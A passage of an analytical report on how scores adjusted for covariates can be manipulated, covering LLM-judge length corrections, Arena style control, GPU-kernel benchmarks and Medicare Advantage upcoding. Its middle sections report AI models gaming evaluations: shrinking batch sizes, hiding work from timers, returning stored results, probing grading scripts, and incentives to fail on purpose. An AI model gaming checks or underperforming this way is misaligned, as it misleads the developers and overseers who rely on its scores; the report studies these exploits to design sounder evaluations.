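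The correction may have estimated the judge's preference for length poorly, or answers of some lengths may really have been better. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Its designers argue that many questions have no single right answer length, and they prefer to state a word limit in each instruction and count any answer that exceeds it as a loss. When tested this way, one version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49 percent of the time.

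In each of these tests, people chose the manipulation by writing the prompts, cutting the answers or setting the word limits. The results therefore show how much manipulation can change an adjusted score, but not whether a model would learn to manipulate the score during training without being told to.

### Correcting the reward used in training

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges and can have the same preference for length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores after the reward model has produced them. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

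score = true reward + bias(length)

The correction estimates the bias at each length from the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight, and then subtracts that bias from the score. This works only if answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If the longer answers in the data are really better, the correction removes reward they deserved.

The most successful variant deducts a fixed amount for every character and then applies the calibration. It improved the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers where one answer in each pair is known to be better. A few models got worse, by about a point at most. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

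Used alone, the fixed deduction reduced the correlation only to 0.209. Huang and colleagues found that reward models favored shorter answers after the deduction, and that the same deduction does not suit reward models that score on different scales. An overcorrected reward encourages the model being trained to write too little.

Huang and colleagues also trained two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to prefer the answers that a reward model had scored highest over those it had scored lowest. With uncorrected scores, the average length of Llama's answers grew from 1,967 characters to more than 2,400. Gemma's grew from 1,521 to 2,365 with one reward model and to 2,106 with another. Compared with training on uncorrected scores, calibration kept answers closer to their original length and raised the win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma.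 Because that win rate is itself adjusted for length, part of the improvement may only reflect agreement between the two length corrections. Training also lowered performance on eight other benchmarks, and calibration reduced that loss, which is more independent evidence that calibration helps.

Training lengthened these models' answers because the reward favoured length. Nobody had told them to write more, so this is good evidence that models can learn to exploit a biased score unprompted. It is not covariate manipulation, because the uncorrected reward made no adjustment for length. The runs with calibrated scores couldn't properly test for covariate manipulation either. Their answers and corrected scores were fixed before training began, so the model couldn't try new lengths and learn which ones the correction scored too highly. A proper test would have a model produce new answers over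 many rounds of training on an adjusted reward, and check whether their length drifted away from what users find helpful.

In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained models over many rounds on an ordinary reward and used the length correction only to evaluate the results. Their model learned to add a short note mentioning the user's personal traits, which raised its reward considerably without improving the answer much. Correcting for length does little to counter this trick because the note adds so few words.

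### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, calls it style control. The standard ranking gives each model a strength, β, chosen so that the differences in strength best predict the votes. Style control adds four covariates, which are the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

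chance that A beats B = logistic(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for one covariate, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 words give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 words give 0.33. Each γ is the effect of that covariate on the votes. The estimate for length was 0.249, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of winning to 56 percent. None of the formatting effects exceeded 0.031.

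The correction moved Grok-2-mini down from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and moved Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the estimates are observational. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the correction would then penalise it for the extra length.

All models share the same γ, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each one. A single developer therefore has little influence on the weight, which makes the truncation attack much less promising. But the developer still controls the covariate. If a model's answers become shorter by one unit of z, the correction adds 0.249 to its strength to make up for the votes that an average model would lose. The developer can therefore raise the model's adjusted strength by shortening its answers if that loses fewer votes than average, or by lengthening them if shortening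 would lose more.

The operator, which later renamed itself LMArena and then Arena, has revised the correction several times. In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji count and tone, after the operator noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. A very positive answer beat a neutral one 64 percent of the time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operator made the unadjusted method the default again for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two covariates that a developer cannot easily change. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left in a new type of comparison. The other corrects for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

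Other evaluators have adopted similar corrections. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard, launched by the company Scale AI in 2025, that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. If users dislike waiting, correcting for loading time offsets the votes that a slow model loses, so a developer could let its model compute for longer without lowering its rank. Length also still affects the choices of newer AI judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices with the votes of Reddit users on questions about academic life. GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal answers, while the users tended to prefer concise ones.

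Clear evidence shows that at least one developer optimised for Arena's votes. Arena's operator described Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The entry fell in rank when Arena controlled for style and sentiment, so the adjustment removed some of what the customisation had gained.

It is much less clear whether developers have also responded to the adjustment. They have the information they would need, since Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* notes that the ranking code is open source. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found in July 2025 that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time, but these measure what voters like, so they could stay constant even if developers changed how their models write. A better test would compare the length and formatting of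 answers from each developer's models before and after August 2024, and track the gap between the models' adjusted and unadjusted ranks. Arena publishes the history of both rankings for text, vision, search and document tasks, but no study appears to have made that comparison.

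## AI agents that can affect baselines, problem size or difficulty estimates

An AI agent that writes and runs code can often affect more of the variables used to adjust its score than a chatbot can. Its program may share a machine with the reference program, or process a smaller problem than the reference does. In training, the evaluator may estimate a question's difficulty from the agent's own success rate. Researchers have recorded many attempts to cheat in such settings, but most falsify the outcome without changing the variables used to adjust it.

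### Shrinking the problem

The clearest case of covariate manipulation comes from a model trained to write faster code for graphics processors. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) trained the model with reinforcement learning on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that involve rewriting machine-learning code to produce the same output in less time. The reward was the speedup over the reference program.

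Each task specifies parameters such as the batch size, the number of inputs the program processes at once. Speedup corrects for these parameters because the reference program and the model's program are supposed to do a job of the same size. The model learned to write programs that reduced the parameters and so finished sooner. Suppose the reference takes 100 milliseconds on a batch of 64 inputs and the model's program would take 80. If the model's program processes only 16 inputs and takes 20 milliseconds, its speedup is 5.0 instead of 1.25, although it takes as long per input as it would on the full batch.

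This is covariate manipulation because the agent reduced the problem size, which the evaluator was correcting for, while the score still used the reference time for the full-size problem. Li and colleagues don't report how many times this exploit occurred or explain how the smaller programs passed a check that compares their output with the reference's.

Their countermeasures apply to exploits of every kind. They added an instruction to keep the parameters unchanged, and they had a second model inspect the code whenever the reward jumped, comparing it with the three most similar known exploits. They also limited how far any reward could stand out from the rest, so that a single very high score could not dominate training. That limit reduces the gain from cheating, but it also reduces the gain from an honest breakthrough.

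The model's other exploits were outcome tampering and did not change the reference time or the problem size. A graphics processor can work through several queues, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. In 82 of the 250 tasks, the model's program moved work to other streams, so the timer stopped too early. The overall speedup appeared to be 18x. In the final results, with the other safeguards in place and a timer that waited for all streams, the average was 3.12x and the median 1.42x. Some programs returned a placeholder and did the computation later, during the correctness check, and others returned stored results.

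### Rejected submissions in SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA found a similar pattern when it built *SOL-ExecBench*. Its agents made about 4,000 submissions, and the evaluators rejected 589 of them (14.5 percent) for exploits. Of these, 259 computed at a lower numerical precision than the task required, 134 replaced timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams, 67 returned stored results, and the rest used rarer tricks. None of the categories involves slowing a baseline or shrinking a batch.

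The 259 low-precision submissions are the hardest to classify. These programs typically computed with 16-bit numbers and converted the answer to 32 bits at the end. Lower precision, like a smaller batch, makes the task easier than the reference's. But the output is complete, and the conversion makes a less accurate result look accurate, so outcome tampering seems the better description. If precision counts as part of problem size, all 259 are cases of covariate manipulation, which would then be the most common exploit in the data.

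The agents also had little opportunity to affect the baseline, because the evaluator prepares the reference timings separately and passes them to the process that runs the submission. The lack of baseline manipulation in these figures therefore doesn't show that the agents would have avoided it if they had been able to do it. The developers also removed problems in which an agent could get a high speedup by exploiting an ambiguity in the task. Some of those may have resembled shrinking the problem, but the developers don't describe them individually.

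### Why SOL-ExecBench uses a hardware limit

A speedup depends on how good the reference program is, and benchmark designers often write the reference to be readable, with little attention to speed. NVIDIA found that programs with a speedup of 3 had closed anywhere from less than 20 percent to more than 80 percent of the gap between the reference and the fastest time the hardware would allow. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore calculates that fastest time for each task and uses it as a fixed target:

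hardware limit = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth)

An agent can't change this limit, because it depends only on the task's specification and the chip. The limit also helps to reveal cheating, because the evaluators investigate any program that appears to beat it. If the limit in the batch example were 50 milliseconds, they would review the program that took 20. An honest program can occasionally beat the limit, because it is calculated from the data's dimensions and not its values, so it doesn't account for shortcuts that a program may find in repetitive data.

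But the score still contains a software baseline:

score = (baseline − limit) ÷ ((program − limit) + (baseline − limit))

A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 milliseconds, the baseline takes 100 and the agent's program takes 80, the score is 0.625. If the agent could slow the baseline to 160 milliseconds, its score would rise to 0.79. With the original baseline, its program would have to run in 64 milliseconds to score that high. The hardware limit reduces the gain from slowing the baseline but doesn't eliminate it. The main protection is that NVIDIA measures the baseline in advance and doesn't release the baseline program.

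Developers could also have an incentive to hold back their agents' best work, because it might become a future baseline. Agents wrote the current baselines over several rounds, in which they could build on each other's valid solutions, and NVIDIA may replace these baselines as stronger solutions appear. If an 80-millisecond program became the new baseline in the example, it would score only 0.5. Reviewers check proposed baselines by hand, but they can't tell from this whether a faster program exists elsewhere. There is no report of anyone holding back for this reason.

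### Attempts to slow the baseline

The closest documented case of an agent weakening the baseline comes from KernelBench tasks, where submitted programs tried to change shared numerical settings. Tam and colleagues guard against this change but don't count the attempts. They also don't separate its two possible benefits to the agent, a slower reference and less precise computation in the agent's own program. Their report shows that agents wrote the kind of code that can weaken a baseline, but not that any agent intended to do so or gained from it.

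Other lists of exploits contain nothing closer to manipulating an adjustment variable. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six types seen in training, all of which make it look as if the model has written new code when it has not. In one, the program calls the original operation, and in another it defines a new routine but never uses it. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks, describes copying of the reference program. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists similar tricks along with timing faults. These exploits belong with outcome tampering because the evaluator credits the agent with a result it did not achieve. However, copying the reference is closer to ignoring the task than to falsifying a measurement.

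Some invalid results may be accidental. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, excluded 17 solutions because its timer could not measure work spread over several streams. It excluded another that had probably obtained the correct answer from memory the reference implementation had just used. Baselines can also be slow by accident. *How to benchmark* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that people often forget to compile a competitor's program with the right settings, which makes it artificially slow. A weak baseline is therefore poor evidence of manipulation unless somebody can trace it to the agent's code.

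How easily an agent can interfere with the reference depends partly on where the evaluator times it. Li and colleagues ran the reference and the model's program on the same processor, in random order, for 30 minutes per candidate. This cancels out changes in the machine's speed, but it also gives the model's program a chance to interfere with the reference. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests code for another type of AI processor, has a design principle that the evaluator should control the measurement. The GSO benchmark, described in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, requires agents to reach 95 percent of the speedup that human experts achieved. An agent can't change what the experts achieved, but the evaluator still has to measure the agent's own speedup.

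A slow baseline also distorts scores more when they have a cut-off. *PerfCodeBench* gives no credit to a program slower than the baseline. Suppose an expert's program takes 50 milliseconds and the program being scored takes 120. The scored program earns nothing if the baseline takes 100 milliseconds, but it earns 36 percent if the baseline slows to 160.

### Difficulty estimated from the model's own success

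Some training rewards depend on how difficult a question is for the model being trained. In Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCompress*, the aim is to encourage short answers to easy mathematics questions and long ones to hard questions. The model attempts each question 32 times. The training program then compares its success rate on that question with a running average over all questions:

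e = success rate on the question − average success rate

length bonus = 0.2 × logistic(−e × z)

reward = 1 + length bonus for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer is longer than the model's average answer to that question. If e is positive, the question counts as easy and shorter answers earn a larger bonus, and if e is negative, it counts as hard and longer answers earn a larger bonus. The model could make a question count as harder by failing some attempts on purpose, which would be covariate manipulation.

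Suppose the model answers 16 of 32 attempts correctly, the average success rate is also 50 percent, and every correct answer is one standard deviation longer than average. Then e is 0 and each correct answer earns a bonus of 0.1. If the model deliberately fails eight of the 16 attempts it would have answered correctly, e falls to −0.25 and the bonus on each of the other eight rises to about 0.112. Those eight gain about 0.1 in total, while the deliberately failed attempts lose 2.1 each, or 16.8 in total.

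Failing an attempt lowers the total score with other numbers too. One failure changes e by 1/32. The bonus on an answer changes by at most 0.05 × |z| for each unit of e, and the absolute values of z for 32 answers add up to at most 32. The other attempts therefore gain at most 0.05 in total, and later effects through the running average add at most another 0.05, while the failed attempt loses at least 2.

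An extremely long failed attempt could also make the correct answers look shorter. If 31 correct answers had the same length and the failed one were far longer, the correct answers' bonuses would rise by about 0.27 in total, which is still much less than 2.

*DeepCompress* gives the model an incentive to change the length of its answers but no incentive to fail. Liang and colleagues originally gave the length bonus to wrong answers too, but restricted it to correct ones because they feared the model would optimize length at the expense of accuracy. They report no deliberate failure. The average success rate rose steadily during training, and the final models were 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest earlier models of the same size.

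A reward proportional to difficulty would be much easier to exploit. Suppose a correct answer earned 1 minus the model's success rate and a wrong one earned nothing. A model that got all 32 attempts right would earn 0, while one that got only 16 right would earn a total of 8.

### Difficulty labelled by the model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCtrl*, trained a model to label each question as easy or hard before answering it. A question counts as easy if the model's success rate over 16 attempts exceeds a threshold, and as hard otherwise. The reward has three parts:

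reward = accuracy + 0.5 × label reward + 0.5 × brevity reward

Accuracy is 1 or −1. The label reward is 1 if the label agrees with the success rate and 0 otherwise. The brevity reward applies only to answers the model has labelled easy, and falls from nearly 1 for a very short answer to 0 for the longest of the 16.

An agent that misreports a hard question as easy loses 0.5 for the label and gains at most 0.5 for brevity, so misreporting never raises its total score. But the margin can be very small. An answer one-tenth as long as the longest gets 0.49 for brevity, compared with 0.50 for an honest label. If brevity had twice the weight, the false label would add 0.98 and misreporting would raise the total score.

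The threshold creates an incentive to fail deliberately that *DeepCompress* does not. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, and the model gets 9 of 16 attempts right but labels them all hard. If it failed one more, the question would count as hard and each of the 16 labels would earn 0.5. The group would gain 8 from the labels and lose 2 from the extra wrong answer. Changing the labels to easy would earn even more, so failing would still not be the best response.

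The length of the longest answer is also a covariate that the model can change. If 16 answers labelled easy all have the same length, none receives a reward for brevity. If the model makes one of them twice as long, the other 15 receive 0.25 each, even if all 16 are correct.

The last two calculations add up the rewards of all 16 attempts, but the training method credits each attempt only with its own reward relative to the others. An attempt that fails or runs long to benefit the others scores worse than they do, so training makes such attempts less likely. The incentive would matter if a model coordinated its attempts to raise their total reward.

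Huang, Wang and colleagues report no manipulation of difficulty estimates. Their model labelled 76 percent of questions easy on a benchmark where it was 74 percent accurate, and over 99 percent easy on one where it was 91 percent accurate. This suggests that the labels broadly followed difficulty, but the percentages can be close even when many individual labels are wrong.

### Frozen difficulty weights

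An evaluator can take difficulty out of an agent's reach by estimating it once and then keeping it fixed. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, did this in a test of agents that repair computer systems. They ran 18 combinations of model and agent software three times on each of 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks have several separately scored checks, with weights based on how often the agents passed them:

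weight = (1 − pass rate) + 0.1

An agent's score on a task is the total weight of the checks it passes, divided by the total weight of all the checks. In one example, an agent fails only the hardest of eight checks and scores about 0.53. It would score 0.875 if all the checks counted equally.

Weights based on a single agent's results would reward deliberate failure. Suppose that agent always passes check A and always fails check B. A's weight would be 0.1 and B's would be 1.1, and the agent would score 8 percent. If it deliberately failed A in 35 percent of its attempts, A's weight would rise to 0.45 and the agent's average score to 19 percent.

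Pooling 18 agents largely removes this incentive. If the other 17 also always passed A and failed B, the same deliberate failures would reduce the agent's score to about 6 percent. But a developer with several models in the pool could still make some fail deliberately to raise another's score. If four of its models failed A every time, A's weight would rise to 0.32 and a fifth model that always passed A would score 23 percent. Nothing in the *InfraBench* results indicates that anyone did this.

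Freezing the weights prevents agents tested later from changing them, and it keeps published scores comparable, since Gao and colleagues will announce any recalculation as a new version. It can't correct earlier manipulation. Developers can also still study the published weights and concentrate on the checks that count most, although the benefit is limited because every task counts equally in the overall score.

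The original pass rates may already include some undeserved passes. Gao and colleagues found 22 commands that agents used to probe the evaluator, including some that ran the grading script and read the reward files. Another agent twice downloaded a published solution. Gao and colleagues disclosed these attempts and kept them in the results. Gaining a pass this way is outcome tampering, but it also makes the check look easier, which lowers its weight for every agent. With up to 54 attempts per check, one undeserved pass lowers the weight by about 0.02.

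### An experiment to isolate covariate manipulation

Direct evidence of covariate manipulation by AI agents consists mainly of two reports. Li and colleagues saw a model shrink the problem, and Tam and colleagues saw programs try to change settings that could slow the baseline. Neither report gives counts or rates, or shows how much of a score came from manipulation. There are incentives to manipulate difficulty estimates, but no reported cases.

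*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) offers a partial model for a better test. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, so the paper used the gap between the two scores to measure reward hacking. But an agent that tries honestly and writes fragile code will also show a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps. An experiment on covariates therefore needs a comparison group that has the same ability and opportunity but no incentive.

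For example, researchers could train copies of one model on the same code-optimisation tasks, always running the reference program on the model's machine. One group's reward would use the reference time recorded on that machine, and the other's would use a time measured in advance elsewhere. Both groups could slow the local reference program, but only the first would gain from it. If the program slowed equally in both groups, the slowdown would probably be accidental. If it slowed more in the first group across several training runs, the model would have learned to manipulate the reference time.

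The researchers would then rerun both programs on a clean machine and split each reported speedup into three factors:

reported speedup = true speedup × baseline inflation × timing error

baseline inflation = recorded baseline time ÷ clean baseline time

timing error = clean program time ÷ recorded program time

Suppose the reference takes 100 milliseconds and the agent's program takes 80 in a clean rerun, but the recorded times were 160 and 40. The reported speedup of 4.0 is the product of a true speedup of 1.25, a baseline inflation of 1.6 from covariate manipulation, and a timing error of 2.0 from outcome tampering. The researchers would also have to check how many inputs the program processed, because a program that shrinks the problem would do so again in the rerun.

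A similar experiment could test for deliberate failure. The first group's reward would depend on difficulty estimated from its own success rate, and the second group's on estimates from a frozen copy of the model. The reward would have to be one that a model could increase by failing, unlike the reward in *DeepCompress*. After training, both groups would answer the same questions, with difficulty no longer affecting the reward. If the first group then did much better than it had in training, and the second did not, the first had probably been failing on purpose.

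## How far Medicare risk scores rise when they set payment

Traditional Medicare is close to the comparison group that studies of AI agents have lacked, because it covers similar patients to private Medicare plans and mostly doesn't pay for extra diagnoses. But people choose between the two programmes, so a private plan's members may have a higher average risk score because they really are sicker. The plan may also have recorded true conditions that traditional Medicare would have left out, or false ones.

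Geruso and Layton found a way to separate the effect of sicker members from the other two explanations. They measure upcoding as the difference between a person's score in a private plan and the score the same person would have had in traditional Medicare. The baseline is therefore what doctors in traditional Medicare would have recorded, even where those records are incomplete. This baseline suits the question of overpayment because the payment weights come from the same incomplete records.

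### Separating coding from patient selection

Suppose a county has four people on Medicare, whose risk scores under traditional coding would be 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. At first only the healthiest belongs to a private plan, so the average is 0.6 in the plan and 1.13 in traditional Medicare. If the person with a score of 0.8 then joins the plan, both averages rise, to 0.7 in the plan and 1.3 in traditional Medicare, although nobody's health or record has changed. The average for the whole county stays at 1.0.

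Now suppose the plan's coding adds 0.064 to each member's score. The county average is 1.016 with one person in the plan and 1.032 with two. Moving people between programmes changes the county average only if the programmes code differently, so Geruso and Layton study that average:

county average = average under traditional coding + ρ × private share

The private share is the fraction of the county's Medicare population in private plans, and ρ is the amount that private coding adds to a score. In the example, the share rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the average score rises by 0.25 × 0.064, or 0.016.

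The data cover 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011. Private enrolment doubled nationally between 2005 and 2011, after a 2003 law created a drug benefit that people could get only through private insurers, and the growth varied widely between counties. The regression compares each county with itself over time:

average score in year t = county effect + year effect + a × private share in year t + b × private share in year t − 1 + controls

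The county effect removes lasting local differences, such as doctors' habits, and the year effect removes national changes. The controls include the age mix of the county's Medicare population and a separate trend for each state.

Each year's score is based on the previous year's diagnoses. A person who switches to a private plan in January 2008 therefore keeps a score based on diagnoses recorded in traditional Medicare in 2007 for the whole year, and the plan's own coding first affects the score in 2009. If coding explains the rise, b should be positive and a close to zero. If people were joining private plans in places where health was getting worse, a would probably be positive too.

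Geruso and Layton found that b was 0.064 and a was close to zero. Scores average 1.0, so private plans gave their members scores about 6.4 percent higher than traditional Medicare would have. Real illness could hardly explain this, because for a county's average to rise by that much, 39 percent of its Medicare population would have to develop diabetes, or 11 percent Parkinson's disease.

Adding the private share from two years earlier brought the total effect to 8.7 percent. Insurers may find more to record the longer they have a member, for example by filling in a doctor's notes in advance with last year's diagnoses. But people who join a private plan at 65 can wait up to two years for a score based on their diagnoses, which would also delay part of the effect. County averages can't separate these two explanations.

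### Checks on the result

Geruso and Layton looked for signs that health had worsened in the counties where private plans grew. The age-and-sex part of the risk score, which comes from Social Security records that insurers can't change, did not vary with private plans' share of enrolment. Neither did the death rate among people over 65 or the rate of new cancer cases in registries that collect diagnoses independently of insurers. The registries covered only about a quarter of the population, and other illnesses could have changed without affecting deaths or cancer. But to explain the higher scores, such a change would also have had to appear a year after private enrolment grew, not in the same year.

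The second study in the paper follows people in Massachusetts who moved from commercial insurance into Medicare at 65. A private plan was chosen by 10,337 of them, while 34,901 chose traditional Medicare with a supplementary policy, and the claims on that policy showed their diagnoses. The difference between the two groups' scores was stable during the three years before Medicare. Afterwards the private group's scores rose faster, and three years later their increase exceeded the other group's by about 10 percent of the average score before Medicare. Over the whole period in Medicare, the excess averaged 4.7 to 5.8 percent.

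People who later chose private plans started with scores about 11 percent lower. Matching the groups on earlier health and other characteristics reduced this difference to about 3 percent but barely changed the estimated effect of private coding. The results apply only to 65-year-olds in one state. They probably understate the effect, because claims omit the diagnoses that insurers add by searching medical charts. One large insurer suggested to Geruso and Layton that such diagnoses make up about 20 percent of those it submits.

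The Massachusetts data also help address a weakness in the county method. Many doctors treat patients from both programmes and might record more diagnoses for all of them as private plans grow. The county average would then rise by more than the difference between the programmes, and the 6.4 percent estimate would be too high. In Massachusetts, the private share had barely changed in the preceding years, so any such spillover had probably already happened, yet the estimate there was similar.

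### Insurers that depend on doctors

An insurer can search charts or send a nurse to a member's home, but its influence over the original record depends on its contracts with doctors.

Geruso and Layton found larger effects where that influence was stronger. Health maintenance organisations, which usually limit members to a network of doctors under contract, had scores about 10 percent higher than traditional Medicare would have given the same people. Scores were about 7 percent higher in preferred provider organisations, whose networks are looser. The increase was smaller still in a type of plan that mostly had no network and couldn't reward doctors for diagnoses, because it paid them standard Medicare rates for each procedure. In plans owned by doctors or hospitals, scores were about 16 percent higher, compared with 6 percent in all other plans.

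All these insurers faced the same payment formula, so the difference probably comes from how easily each could manipulate the scores. A plan that owns its medical practices can pay doctors partly according to their patients' risk scores, and managers can press doctors whose patients have low scores to raise them. But integrated plans may also differ in other ways. For example, doctors who share one set of records might overlook fewer conditions. Geruso and Layton call their evidence on integration suggestive, and found no significant difference between for-profit and non-profit plans.

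An agent that works through subordinates must first get them to help manipulate its adjusted score. If they gain nothing from that score, the evaluator has some protection, even when the agent has a strong incentive to manipulate. An AI agent that delegates work to other agents might face the same obstacle, but not if their developer trained them all on the same reward.

### The flat correction

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began reducing all private-plan risk scores by 3.41 percent in 2010. Congress later set a minimum reduction, which was about 4.9 percent in 2014 and rose gradually to 5.9 percent in 2018 (MedPAC, 2022). CMS can make a larger reduction but never has.

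Geruso and Layton estimate that coding would have cost Medicare an extra $10.2 billion, or $649 per member, in 2014 without the correction. That year's correction reduced this to about $2.4 billion, or $151 per member.

Like the flat deduction in the signal-jamming model, the correction leaves insurers with most of their incentive to add diagnoses. In KFF's example of a man with diabetes and heart failure, it lowers the insurer's payment by about $690, but an extra diagnosis of morbid obesity still raises the payment by nearly $2,000.

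### How MedPAC estimates coding intensity

MedPAC needs an estimate for the whole country every year, and uses a simpler method than the county regressions. A 2023 presentation by MedPAC (2023) lists the four inputs, which are the average risk score in each programme and the average score that demographic facts alone would give. They combine as follows:

coding intensity = (private score ÷ private demographic score) ÷ (traditional score ÷ traditional demographic score) − 1

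Suppose members of private Medicare plans have an average risk score of 1.08 and, because they are slightly younger, an average demographic score of 0.98, while both averages are 1.00 in traditional Medicare. Coding intensity is then 1.08 ÷ 0.98 − 1, or about 10 percent.

This method assumes that people with the same demographic profile are equally healthy in both programmes. MedPAC (2026) lists this as a limitation in a summary of its risk adjustment research, because the method attributes the whole remaining gap to coding rather than worse health. The estimate is too high if private plan members are sicker than their demographics suggest, and too low if they are healthier, as the people who chose private plans in Massachusetts seem to have been. AJMC's *Similar chronic condition rates in MA FFS beneficiaries raise concerns* also suggests that they aren't much sicker, reporting that four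 of five chronic conditions were about equally common in the two programmes.

In March 2025, MedPAC estimated coding intensity for that year at 16 percent, or 10 percent after the flat correction. A year later it lowered the corrected figure for 2025 to 6 percent because new data showed that risk scores had grown more slowly than expected. For 2026 it projects 10 percent before the correction and 4 percent after. The further fall is mainly due to a new payment formula that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026.

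MedPAC estimates that coding costs $22 billion in 2026. KFF attributes a figure of $28 billion for 2026 to MedPAC, but this matches MedPAC's estimate for 2025. The years are easy to confuse because the total extra payment is $76 billion in both. The 2026 total consists of $57 billion from selection and $22 billion from coding, less $3 billion that private plans would otherwise have saved. With $28 billion for coding, the total would be $82 billion.

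### The estimate by CMS officials

In January 2026, CMS officials published a much lower estimate. *An Updated Analysis of Coding Pattern Differences in Medicare Advantage*, by Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, puts the coding difference that remains after the flat correction at 1.5 to 2.0 percent. According to Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, the officials used 2022 data to calculate what the scores would have been under the new formula, which drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes. The officials estimated the coding difference in the same general way as MedPAC and found that the new formula roughly halved it.

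The estimates differ mainly in the formula and year they describe:

| Estimate | Formula | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Old | about 16% | 10% |
| 2022, recalculated by CMS officials | New | about 7.5–8% | 1.5–2% |
| 2025, as projected in March 2025 | Partly new | 16% | 10% |
| 2025, as revised in March 2026 | Partly new | about 12% | 6% |
| 2026, as projected in March 2026 | New | 10% | 4% |

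The officials and MedPAC nearly agree on how much the new formula reduces coding intensity. The officials' calculation implies a reduction of 8 to 8.5 percentage points, and MedPAC estimates 2.9 points in each of the three years of the phase-in, or 8.7 in total. The gap between 1.5–2 percent and 4 percent therefore comes mostly from what happened after 2022. As KFF points out, coding intensity has tended to grow over time, and MedPAC's figure includes four more years of growth. Growth of about half a percentage point a year would reconcile the estimates.

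The officials assumed that insurers would code as they had in 2022, when the old formula set their payments, so their figure also leaves out any response to the new formula. Adler and colleagues conclude that the paper probably overstates how much the formula reduces coding in practice, since insurers may look for diagnoses that still raise their payments. The 4 percent is also uncertain, because MedPAC has risk scores only up to 2024 and projects the rest.

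### The arguments of insurers, CMS and MedPAC

Insurers argue that MedPAC's estimates depend too much on its methods. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a finding that a new method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments in 2024, although the programme had not changed. The method clearly matters, since even two versions of MedPAC's earlier approach, which tracked how much faster scores grew in private plans, gave coding intensities of 10.8 and 13.2 percent for 2021, as MedPAC showed in 2023. The large revision for 2025 is another reason to treat projections with caution.

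Buck's memo wrongly treats the officials' 1.5–2 percent and MedPAC's earlier 10 percent as competing measurements of the same thing. Both figures are for 2022, but under different formulas. The officials' finding that the new formula halves the difference depends on the difference having been large under the old formula.

The minimum deduction of 5.9 percent doesn't quite cover the difference in coding, because CMS's own estimate is above zero even without any growth since 2022. CMS can still argue that the new formula has already dealt with most of the problem and that a larger flat deduction would be a blunt addition. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), an article by the insurers' trade association AHIP, quotes the agency's conclusion that the minimum deduction "is sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns" and adds that cuts could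 raise premiums or reduce benefits.

Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* similarly concludes that CMS's projections imply its proposed changes for 2027 would reduce the coding difference by 2.4 percentage points, less than the 4 points that MedPAC estimates remain.

MedPAC's best argument is that it estimates what Medicare will pay under the current formula, including whatever insurers have done in response. It also checks its results against what insurers expect to spend. If coding and selection had no effect, insurers' bids would imply that they cut their members' medical spending to 28 percent below traditional Medicare's level. With MedPAC's estimates the figure is 18 percent, closer to the 12 to 16 percent that recent studies found. This check supports MedPAC's estimate of the two effects combined, but it can't show how much of the total is due to coding.

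The dispute continues. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, reports that MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended its estimates to an industry audience in September. The Congressional Budget Office recently projected the total extra payment, including selection, at 5 to 10 percent, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). MedPAC's equivalent figure is 14 percent. For coding alone in 2026, 4 percent is the better estimate, because the officials' figure is for a year when the new formula wasn't in use.

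### Differences between insurers

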